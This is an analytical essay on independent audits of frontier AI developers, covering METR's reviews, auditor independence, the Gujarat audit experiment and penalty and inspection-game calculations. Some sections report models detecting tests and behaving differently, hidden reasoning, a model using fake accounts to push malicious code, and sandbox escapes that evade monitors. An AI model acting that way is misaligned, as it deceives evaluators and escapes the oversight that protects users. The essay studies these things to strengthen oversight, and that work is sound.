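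METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports go further than testing a model, because METR judges the company's whole argument. After reading drafts with and without redactions, METR agreed with Anthropic that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not negligible risk of sabotage (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). For a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026, METR (2026) combined non-public evidence from Anthropic with its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete.

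METR's next review was more critical. In February 2026, Anthropic had argued that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. It based this partly on a survey about how people used the model. In May, METR (2026) wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." The survey had too few respondents and too few answer choices, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It had also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research to a dangerous degree long before automating all of it.

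METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, but by May its own tests suggested that the model couldn't do the research in question, and nobody had publicly reported that it could. Reviewing the argument as well as the conclusion is more useful than reviewing the conclusion alone, because a company that reaches the right answer by a weak argument may get the next one wrong. METR published its original review along with an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's corrections, and expected the company to revise the public report to match.

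METR's assessment of Anthropic's research in the autumn of 2026 is the closest to AAL-2. It took months, and METR saw scores for unreleased models, forecasts for a future one, and data on training and on how Anthropic divided its computing power. METR also interviewed staff, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But METR answered only one question, how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and didn't check whether Anthropic had followed its release rules.

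Even with this much access, METR remained uncertain about the most important number, how much progress had sped up. It estimated that the speed had roughly doubled, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Under Anthropic's policy, a threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research and AI is the likely cause. Cotra (2026) concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have crossed this threshold already. In a filing for investors that same week, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

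Both readings fit METR's range, which extends well above and below two. A higher assurance level could rule out false data from Anthropic, but it wouldn't necessarily show which reading is right, because nobody yet has a precise way of measuring how fast AI is improving.

### When conclusions expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered events only up to 15 July, a month before it came out (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Risk Report*). On 5 November, 16 weeks after that cutoff, METR published its review of the report's section on automated research. In the meantime, Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1. METR limited its finding of low risk to "July 15th models", but someone who read only the headline could easily have taken it as reassurance about the models in use in November.

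The August report also shows how quickly a company's own conclusions can change. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the security blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developer didn't intend, from "very low" to "low". It kept its rating for automated research at "low" but was less confident in it, because its models now scored too well on the best tests for those tests to measure their capabilities.

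Anthropic also disclosed that its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous requests, had a gap that no one there noticed for eleven months. It then revised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. Regular tests of the live filters might have helped, but an expiry date on the assessment wouldn't have helped much, because the assessment was wrong while people were still relying on it.

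Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check each part of a company as often as that part tends to change. Governance and safety culture might need a thorough review once or twice a year. A new model or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would monitor the filters and settings continuously. Each certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version and safety settings, and would automatically become invalid if any of them changed significantly.

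It is hard to decide which changes are significant enough to suspend a certificate. Suppose every change to a filter suspends it until an auditor has spent three weeks checking the change. A developer that changes its filters every two weeks would never have a valid certificate, and customers would learn to ignore suspensions. If only a new model suspends the certificate, the developer could rebuild most of the product under the old name and keep its certificate. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the field hasn't agreed on a threshold.

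### Models that recognise a test

In 2015, American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect an emissions test and pollute less during the test. An AI model can learn in training to recognise a test and behave differently in it, without anyone programming it to, and its developer may not know.

Recent models often bring up, unprompted, the possibility that they are being tested. In 96% of runs of a pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning. A model can consider whether it is being tested without concluding that it is, and even that conclusion doesn't show that the model would otherwise have acted differently.

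Anthropic's researchers look inside the model for signs that it treats the situation as a test, then judge whether this influenced a real choice. They found that it did in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. But the company gave little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed as a result, as cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. If awareness made the model better behaved, the tests understate the danger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of tests may be more common than the company believes.

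A model's behavior can also depend on who is testing it. In *User awareness in frontier models*, the Transluce study of how models treat AI companies' staff, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave Claude the same tasks under 280 different user identities. When the user was a well-known person in AI rather than an ordinary user, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would do what it had just said it would, and it graded answers 0.11 points lower out of ten.

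Those averages are too small to affect most audits, but some individuals had a much larger effect. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points and it was 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. In a follow-up, 22 of 24 models from several companies reported lower confidence when she was the user, and the drop was statistically significant in 16. The researchers stress that these results aren't evidence about the people themselves. They mostly measured stated attitudes rather than performance on important tasks, so it isn't clear how much a famous evaluator would distort a real safety test.

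These shifts are also hard to detect. Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned the user's identity in 30% of its written reasoning, while the latest Claude and GPT models did so less than 3% of the time, even though their behaviour still changed. This makes reading a model's reasoning, a method evaluators have depended on, less reliable. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used AI to review the model's reasoning, which helped it decide that the model probably wasn't underperforming on purpose (METR, *Progress Report*, 2025). A future model could do more of its thinking without writing it down. AISI found that, without writing any working, GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for the best earlier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the properties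 that make it possible to monitor models are weakening faster than AISI expected.

One important result is already hard to interpret because the models may have known they were being tested. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 when researchers repeated the exercise that had gone wrong in July. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Either could lead to the same score, but only better training would make the models safer outside the test.

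Bad behaviour in a test is easier to interpret than good behaviour, so an auditor should give more weight to a failed test than to a passed one. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was attacking were simulated, but Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that its reasons for thinking so were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence even when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation.

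Chiodo, the Cambridge mathematician, told Krywko that testers have to sample the model "when it doesn't think that you're looking". They could do this by examining records of real use. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replied that this doesn't let anyone anticipate new problems. He is right that ordinary use may not reveal a rare and dangerous ability until somebody exploits it. But auditors need these records as well as tests, because the records are a good way to check whether the behaviour they saw in testing continues afterwards.

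Auditors can also make tests more realistic. Zhong and colleagues warn that tests full of invented names and companies may miss how a model treats real and powerful people. Another option is to run the same scenario twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once with as few as possible, and publish the difference. A large difference would show that the model behaves differently when it sees signs of a test, but no difference could mean that it recognised both versions as tests. Steinhardt told Krywko that "we don't really know how to solve it as a field".

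An auditor can rely less on the model's good behaviour by also checking the controls meant to contain it if it behaves badly, though these are imperfect too. In the most weakly protected of AISI's simulated sandboxes, which are sealed environments for running a model, 45% of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with below 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor had access to the model's actions but not its reasoning, yet it detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

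## Who chooses, pays and checks the auditor

An auditor is independent of a company if the company can't reward or punish the auditor for what it finds. This depends on who selects the auditor, who pays it, who decides whether it gets access next time, and who can publish the findings or punish someone over them.

If the company controls all four, audits can be biased even when every auditor is honest. Suppose the safety evidence for a new model is borderline, and five competent auditors each have an even chance of sincerely judging it adequate. If a regulator picks one at random, the developer has a 50% chance of a clean report. If the developer can sound out all five before hiring one, and their judgments are independent, the chance that at least one will be satisfied is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. The developer will probably rehire the satisfied auditor next year, so lenient auditors get more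 work than strict ones.

Money and access can also change how an individual auditor behaves. An auditor that wants next year's contract can favor the developer without falsifying anything. It can accept a manager's explanation instead of asking for more files, or drop a criticism that is true but hard to prove.

In AI, the company usually controls all four. Brundage and colleagues report that developers take part voluntarily, under confidential contracts negotiated case by case, and sometimes don't disclose who the evaluators were. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), researchers who test models without a company's permission risk losing access or facing legal threats. METR, an evaluator, says that five developers have given it access and tokens (in effect, free use of their models), which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. An evaluator that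 fell out with a developer could lose some of the tools it uses every day.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether these arrangements matter comes from factories in India. In 1996 a court in the state of Gujarat ordered highly polluting plants to hire private auditors to visit three times a year, measure pollution and report to the state regulator. Each audit team needed scientific qualifications and a new certificate every two years, and could audit at most 15 plants a year. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed a false report could lose its certificate. But the plants chose and paid their auditors, and hardly anyone checked the work.

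Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At the prices they charged, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different system for two years. They randomly chose about half of 473 plants around Gujarat's two largest cities to follow new rules. Each of these plants had to accept an auditor the researchers assigned at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit. Engineering colleges that never audited such plants made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the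 colleges' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also visited some plants under the old rules. They found 59% of these plants above the legal limit for airborne dust and soot, while the auditors had reported 7%. About 73% of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges'. The auditors had apparently been inventing numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, they had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

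The new rules cut these false reports by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and the same firm reported more violations where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors. But 39% of auditors' dust readings under the new rules were still just below the limit, compared with 14% of the colleges' readings.

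Plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL, the research network to which the researchers belong, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants in its case study *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, but the paper itself reports a clear fall only for water. A few extremely dirty plants also account for much of the difference, and capping the highest 1% of readings roughly halves it. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants had the most reason to clean up, because the regulator mostly reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off the electricity, for plants far over the limit.

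Because Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, they can't say how much each contributed, but there are some clues. Reported pollution jumped just as accuracy pay began, and auditors whose work the colleges had recently checked became more accurate even at plants under the old rules. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because checks achieve little if a plant can still hire a lenient auditor, and random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work. They tentatively estimate the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

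In 2015 Gujarat introduced software that assigns auditors at random across the state, so neither the regulator nor the auditor can choose the assignment. J-PAL gives no figures on the accuracy of audits since then. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the benefits might fade, for example if auditors began colluding with the people who check their work.

### What carries over to AI

Gujarat's old system already had certificates, rotation, limits on workload and a threat of disqualification. These safeguards did not prevent widespread false reporting as long as plants chose and paid the auditors and nobody checked the readings. Proposals for AI audits include most of the same safeguards.

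The warning about price also applies to AI audits. Brundage and colleagues estimate that even the most basic audit they describe costs $300,000 to $600,000, so a developer that buys a company-wide audit for $50,000 is probably paying for a certificate rather than a thorough audit.

Rewarding auditors for accuracy is much harder in AI. Water leaving a factory contains a definite amount of waste, so if an auditor and a college use the same method and get very different results, the regulator has good reason to suspect the auditor. An AI model can answer the same question differently each time, as Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out, and evaluators often can't see how it reached an answer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very difficult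 to build. Suppose one team estimates that AI has made a developer's research 1.4 times faster and another estimates 2.6. Both figures are within the range METR gave for Anthropic in October, so the disagreement doesn't show that either team was careless, and paying them to agree would only encourage them to guess each other's answers.

But an audit also contains many simple facts that a second team can check, such as whether the auditor reran a test, interviewed the people it listed, or saw an approval dated before the launch. Random checks of these facts would probably catch invented evidence, though not poor judgement.

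The AI industry is also much smaller. Gujarat's experiment had 42 audit firms in its first year, while only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier developer. Random assignment among three evaluators would still stop a company from picking its favourite, but each evaluator would soon be assigned to the same companies again. Evaluators also need time to learn how a developer works, so changing evaluators every year would be wasteful. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in such cases.

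### Enron, Boeing and Volkswagen

Enron, an American energy company, collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, was also its consultant, a conflict that *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime* cites as a reason for rules on independence. In 2000 Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing Enron and $27 million from other work for it. The total was well under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could easily have survived without Enron, but the Houston partners who ran the account had much more to lose. A client can therefore put dangerous pressure on the people who sign an audit even when it provides little of their firm's revenue.

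In 2002 the Sarbanes-Oxley Act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect and discipline auditors, and restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to companies they audit. The company still chooses and pays its auditor, but the Act gave the job of hiring to a committee of the company's board. Three former heads of the American financial regulator wanted to make companies change audit firms regularly, which Congress didn't require.

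The evidence on these reforms is mixed but fairly encouraging. *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (Gipper, Leuz and Maffett, 2020) found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings news after the board began inspecting their auditors, which suggests that investors trusted the accounts more. But Brundage and colleagues write that financial auditing was prone to "rubber stamping" before the 2008 crisis, several years after the Act. They also cite evidence that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings personally.

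Boeing's failure was different because the people checking the 737 MAX on the regulator's behalf were Boeing employees. Their managers influenced their pay and promotion, so a rule about which outside firm to hire would not have helped. In 2020 Congress required the regulator to approve these employees individually and banned companies from interfering with their work. In 2024 an expert panel set up under the same law found that Boeing had reorganised the system and made retaliation harder, but that managers could still retaliate through decisions on pay and layoffs. A government that requires AI audits but can't hire enough experts may be tempted to delegate the work to developers' own staff.

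Volkswagen's test-detecting software would have fooled even an independent laboratory. Researchers at West Virginia University helped expose it by measuring emissions on real roads. The European Union began requiring road tests for new models in 2017, and in roadside measurements since then, diesel cars approved under the new rules have emitted far less nitrogen oxide than earlier ones. An AI auditor likewise needs the freedom to choose tests the company doesn't know about in advance, however the auditor is appointed and paid.

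### Comparing the remedies

Most of the proposed remedies deal with only one or two of the company's sources of influence.

| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled funding | No single developer pays its own auditor | Developers may jointly control the fund |
| Assignment by a third party | The developer can't shop for a lenient auditor | Few qualified auditors to choose from |
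| Payment by insurers | The payer loses money if the auditor misses a risk | Insurers don't bear the full cost of a catastrophe |
| Payment by government | The auditor doesn't need the developer's money | Budgets and priorities change with politics |
| Revenue limits | The auditor can afford to lose a client | Few frontier developers to serve as clients |
| Cooling-off periods | Auditors can't move straight to or from a developer | Excludes many of the best-qualified people |
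| AEF-1 standard | Readers learn about conflicts and restrictions | The developer still controls access |
| Body that audits auditors | Auditors risk punishment for poor work | Needs a law to have real power |

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund, with the Frontier Model Forum bringing together the founding members and contributing the first money. If this industry body also chose the auditors, the companies would still be collectively choosing their own. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) treats collecting the money and distributing it as separate problems. Developers could pay a compulsory levy while someone else assigns the auditors.

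Insurers have a strong reason to want accurate audits, because they lose money when they underestimate a risk. But an insurer that has sold a $500 million policy loses the same amount whether a disaster costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so it has little reason to pay for audits of the worst cases. Brundage and colleagues think insurance is better suited to the everyday risks of using AI than to the much more uncertain risks of developing it. Some insurers have begun excluding harm caused by AI from their policies.

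Other industries commonly limit how much of an audit firm's fees can come from one client, typically to 10% or 15%. A firm that earned the same from every client would need at least ten clients to meet the lower limit and seven to meet the higher one. The Future of Life Institute graded only nine companies in its July index, so a firm that audits only AI developers might have to audit nearly the whole industry. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher limit, or that auditors could also serve other kinds of companies. Arthur Andersen would have easily met either limit, so a useful rule would also apply to the individual partner or team.

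Enron is a better argument for restricting what else an auditor sells to the company. Anthropic's first partner for embedded evaluation was Accenture, which had agreed in December 2025 to form a business group with Anthropic to help companies adopt Claude. That gives Accenture a good commercial reason not to upset Anthropic, though it doesn't show that the firm's evaluators will be lenient.

Personal ties are harder to regulate. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for people who move from developers to auditors or the reverse. They would also bar lead auditors from directly owning shares in the company they audit and require the rest of the team to disclose theirs. But many frontier developers have been privately owned, which makes it hard for former employees to sell their shares quickly. As a compromise, people who recently left a developer could do narrow technical tasks under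 a lead auditor who has no such ties. They acknowledge that the lead auditor could end up in charge in name only, while the people with ties do the real work.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends rotating evaluators so they don't become too familiar with the company. It also warns that a company could undermine evaluators' independence by controlling their notes and records. Rotating auditors every three years didn't stop plants in Gujarat from finding another lenient one, so rotation is probably most useful when the company doesn't choose the replacement.

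*AEF-1* is the first set of standards for frontier AI evaluations. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, which METR, Transluce, RAND, AVERI and four other organisations founded in December 2025. Under AEF-1, an evaluator's payment can't depend on its findings, and the evaluator must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. The evaluator must also say who did the work, what they examined, and what limits the developer placed on access and publication. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks and helped write the standard, says it meets the requirement for adequate access by testing versions as close as possible to the ones companies will release.

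Disclosure lets readers give less weight to a report if its evaluator had only three days and the company could veto the text. But an evaluator can disclose that it depends on a developer without becoming less dependent. SecureBio also describes its own compliance, and readers would have more reason to trust that description if an outsider had checked it.

### Checking the auditors

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit body, modelled on the PCAOB, to set standards for AI auditors, accredit them, inspect their work and withdraw accreditation from bad ones. To inspect an audit, the body could give a second auditor the same access and have it repeat the work, much as the colleges repeated readings in Gujarat. The body would also need protection from the people it supervises, so they recommend giving a significant share of board seats to people from outside both the AI and auditing industries,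 and letting several governments appoint and remove members.

A body like this would need a law authorizing it to fine anyone, and basic questions about who qualifies are still open. In its *Call for participants* (June 2026), the European Commission asked experts what independence and qualifications the EU should require of outside evaluators.

The body could also protect auditors from companies. An auditor may worry that a developer will sue if a critical report drives down the developer's share price, and auditors typically have far less money than developers. The safest course for auditors is to avoid the riskiest companies, which most need an audit. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. They add that the law shouldn't let both the developer and the auditor escape liability for harm.

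Without legal powers, an auditor has few ways to respond when a company refuses access. It can assume the worst and give a bad grade, but this can backfire. AI Lab Watch, which rated developers' safety practices, gave Google a poor score for security because the company had disclosed so little. *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, by the Redwood researcher Buck, reports that some people at Google DeepMind then found the ratings less credible. If the auditor makes its best guess instead, companies benefit from withholding damaging evidence. A legal right to see the evidence would avoid this dilemma.

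### Government auditors or private ones

A government auditor doesn't depend on keeping clients. A legislature can give it a budget, the right to demand evidence and the power to punish, which would take all four forms of control away from the company. A government auditor can also use classified information about weapons or foreign spies that a private firm might never see.

But a government agency doesn't get these powers simply by being public. The UK AI Security Institute has tested many models by agreement with their developers, and an agency that relies on goodwill has some of the same reasons as METR to avoid offending a company. Governments also have conflicts of interest. A government that buys AI for its armed forces, or wants its companies to stay ahead of China's, may not welcome a report that delays a launch.

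Public inspectors can also fail. Gujarat's court brought in private auditors because government inspections seemed to be failing, and the American aviation regulator handed much of its work to Boeing. The best results in Gujarat came from dividing the work. Private firms took the measurements, other people chose, paid and checked those firms, and the regulator kept the power to close a plant. A similar division seems the best model for AI, since a public body could assign and check the auditors without employing every specialist itself.

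The state would still need its own experts to judge whether an audit is any good. The European think tank interface wants the EU and its member states to fund a market of private assessors and to consider expanding their own evaluation bodies.

An American public body would have trouble winning trust in China, as would a Chinese one in the United States. Chinese law restricts the transfer of important data abroad, and American rules can block deals that would give China access to AI technology. Brundage and colleagues knew of no case in which outsiders had tested a Chinese system before its release. The oversight body would be more credible if several governments helped run it, but the legal barriers would remain.

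### The shortage of experts without ties

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that only a few hundred people worked full-time on outside safety evaluations of frontier AI. Many of the experts best qualified to join them own shares in a frontier developer. Organisations that promote independent audits also draw on people with ties to developers. AVERI's founder, for example, used to be OpenAI's policy chief. Somebody who has prepared a model for release knows which records to ask for, but may also have friends at the company or hope to work there again.

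Strict independence rules would therefore make the shortage worse at first. If a country banned everyone who had worked for a frontier developer in the past three years, it might be left with auditors whom a company could easily mislead. It makes more sense to apply the strictest rules to the people who lead and sign the audit, and let specialists with disclosed ties advise on narrow questions.

Auditors could also come from outside the industry. Large accounting and security firms know how to examine records and test defences, and could work with small groups that understand AI. Brundage and colleagues also suggest training university researchers, who have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income. A doctoral student who audits a developer may apply for a job there soon afterwards, so universities would need cooling-off rules too.

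## When an audit changes what a company does

Accurate audits led Gujarat's dirtiest plants to cut pollution because the regulator could cut off their electricity. An accurate audit of an AI developer will have little effect unless the company stands to lose something from a bad finding. How much it must stand to lose depends on what it gains by breaking its word and on its chances of getting away with it.

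### The deterrence condition

Suppose a company would gain *g* by breaking a commitment, for instance by skipping a safety test that would delay a release. Let *a* be the chance that someone audits the company, *d* the chance that the audit detects the breach, *e* the chance that a finding leads to a penalty, and *F* the size of that penalty. The company pays only if all three things happen, so a company moved only by expected cost will keep the commitment when

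*a* × *d* × *e* × *F* ≥ *g*.

A company that is certain to be audited pays the penalty *F* for a quarter of such breaches if the auditor detects half of them and half of those findings are penalized. To deter a breach worth $50 million to the company, *F* must therefore be at least $200 million.

For a frontier developer, $50 million is not a large gain. A company with $18 billion in annual sales takes in about that much every day. If a new model would raise its sales by a tenth, releasing the model ten days early would bring in an extra $50 million.

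Deterrence depends on what the company's managers believe the probabilities are. If they think the auditor has only a 10% chance of detecting the breach, *F* has to be $1 billion. Better auditors and more determined prosecutors can make up for a small penalty, but only to a point. Even if every breach led to a penalty, a penalty below $50 million would not deter a breach worth $50 million.

### What the laws allow

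California's SB 53 falls far below that minimum. According to the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a large developer faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for failing to follow its own safety framework, making a false statement about its compliance, or failing to report a serious incident. New York's amended law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Illinois's SB 315, now the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538*, both set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The Illinois law also penalises a developer for skipping its required audit.

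The European Union can impose much larger fines. *Article 101* of its AI Act sets the maximum for a provider of general-purpose models at 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Law | Highest penalty | Who enforces it | Largest gain deterred if a quarter of breaches lead to the highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force | $1 million per violation | State attorney general | $250,000 |
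| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | State attorney general | $250,000, then $750,000 |
| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | State attorney general | $250,000, then $750,000 |
| EU AI Act, fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of turnover or €15 million | European Commission | $150 million, for a company with a turnover of $20 billion |

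A company with $20 billion in annual sales takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. California would have to impose its maximum penalty 200 times to reach $200 million, and New York or Illinois would have to impose theirs 68 times. SB 53 doesn't define how to count violations, so a prosecutor might treat each skipped test as a separate violation, but one release seems unlikely to involve 200.

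Legislators chose to lower some of these figures. California cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the state legislature. New York also reduced its maximums, which had been $10 million and $30 million, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains. In the example, even a $30 million fine would have deterred a gain of only $7.5 million. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53's aim as producing evidence about AI risks to inform later policies. A low cap may be good enough for that, since most companies will probably file their reports, but it would do little to deter a company from hiding a very bad test result.

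The European maximum would deter the $50 million breach for any company with a turnover above about $6.7 billion. But the Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so it may fine a company less than the maximum. If it fined the $20 billion company a tenth of the maximum, the $60 million fine would deter only breaches that gain the company up to $15 million. A developer that breaks a promise in its own framework is also liable only if it breaks one of the AI Act's rules. The American laws, by contrast, make the company's own promises binding but set small penalties for breaking them.

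Europe deals better with companies that hide evidence. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, get access to models and require corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The maximum fine for refusing access is the same as for the underlying infringement, so a company can't limit its fine by keeping investigators out. In Illinois, a developer could save money by skipping a thorough audit, because the penalty for missing its first required audit is at most $1 million, while Brundage and colleagues estimate that an audit at the second of their four levels costs $1 million or more.

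### Blocked releases, lost customers and publicity

The power to stop a release is a much stronger threat than a small fine. Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores the request. If a provider offers to reduce a serious risk, the Commission can make that offer binding.

Blocking a release costs the company more when the product is more valuable, which makes it a useful penalty. Suppose a company skips a test to release a model ten days early, and every day of sales is worth the same. If a quarter of such breaches lead to a block, the block has to last at least 40 days to remove the incentive, whether the model earns $5 million a day or $50 million. The regulator can therefore set the length of the block without knowing how much the company stood to gain. But officials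 must be willing to take a popular product away from its users, and if they aren't, *e* will be very small.

New York and Illinois bar large developers from operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement, but the statement doesn't depend on passing an audit. It mostly covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

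Customers and the press can punish a company without waiting for a prosecutor. If a published finding costs the company *L* in lost contracts and reputation, the condition becomes

*a* × *d* × (*e* × *F* + *L*) ≥ *g*.

With California's $1 million maximum and the other numbers unchanged, *L* has to be at least $99.5 million. A few large customers could impose a loss of that size, for example if a government department and several banks required a clean audit in their contracts. But they would have to learn about the finding and have another supplier available. Illinois will require developers to publish a summary of each audit and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. If the summary is vague or the redactions are heavy, *L* may be close to zero.

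### Why a larger penalty may not reduce breaches

The deterrence condition treats the chance of an audit as fixed. In practice, an auditor with a limited budget chooses which companies to audit partly by guessing which are cheating, while the companies guess which of them will be audited. Game theorists call this an inspection game. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the study of these games to the arms control problems of the 1960s.

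In the simplest version, the company and the auditor choose at the same time. Suppose breaking the commitment gains the company $50 million, the penalty is $200 million, and an audit costs $2 million and always detects a breach. A breach does $20 million of harm to the public unless an audit catches it in time. The auditor acts for the public, which pays for the audits but doesn't count the penalty as income. The table gives the company's result and then the public's, in millions of dollars.

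| | Auditor audits | Auditor doesn't audit |
|---|---|---|
| Company breaks the commitment | −150, −2 | +50, −20 |
| Company keeps the commitment | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the auditor always audited, the company would comply and the audits would waste money. If the auditor then stopped, the company would cheat. The only stable outcome is for both to be unpredictable. The auditor audits 25% of the time, because the expected penalty for cheating is then $50 million and the company gains nothing by it. The company cheats 10% of the time, because skipping an audit then costs the public an expected $2 million, the same as the cost of an audit.

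Doubling the penalty to $400 million reduces the number of audits but not the number of breaches. The auditor now needs to audit only 12.5% of the time to keep the expected penalty at $50 million. The company still cheats 10% of the time, because that rate depends only on the cost of an audit and the harm an audit prevents. If breaches became any rarer, audits would no longer be worth their cost and the auditor would stop.

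Some of these results depend on the model's assumptions. In *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), an inspection can miss a violation. If audits in the example detected only half of the breaches, companies would cheat 20% of the time. The inspector in that model also keeps the fine, so larger fines do reduce violations by making inspections more worthwhile. Paying AI auditors this way would be risky because they would profit from reporting breaches that never happened.

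*Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) questions the result itself. It simulates limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy whichever of their peers are doing better. Very high penalties usually eliminated crime, as did penalties barely larger than the gain from it, while penalties in between worked worst. When inspectors were extremely scarce, the size of the penalty stopped mattering, and crime took over if it was rare at the start, because inspectors then had little reason to inspect. Frontier developers are also few, but they have lawyers and make plans, so a model of people copying their peers is weak evidence about them. It is still plausible that early success would weaken auditing, since a legislature that sees two years of clean audits may well cut the budget.

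### Committing in advance

An auditor can avoid this trap by committing to an audit rate before the company decides what to do. Avenhaus and colleagues call this leadership. In the example with a $200 million penalty, the auditor announces that it will audit 26% of the time, using a public lottery to decide when. The expected penalty for a breach is $52 million, so the company complies. The public pays an average of $0.52 million for audits and suffers no harm from breaches, compared with an expected loss of $2 million when both sides choose at once.

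The larger penalty of $400 million also becomes useful, because the auditor can commit to a rate of 13% and the company will still comply, which halves the cost to $0.26 million.

Auditors find it hard to commit to auditing because once the company complies, every audit looks like a waste. The auditor will be tempted to skip a few, and a company that expects this will start cheating again. A law that fixes the schedule removes the temptation. Illinois will require an audit every year from 2028, according to Wilson Sonsini, so the chance of an audit should be close to 1. The same problem then arises within each audit, where the company has to guess which records the auditor will open. The auditor could address this by publishing in advance how many randomly chosen release decisions and filter changes it will examine.

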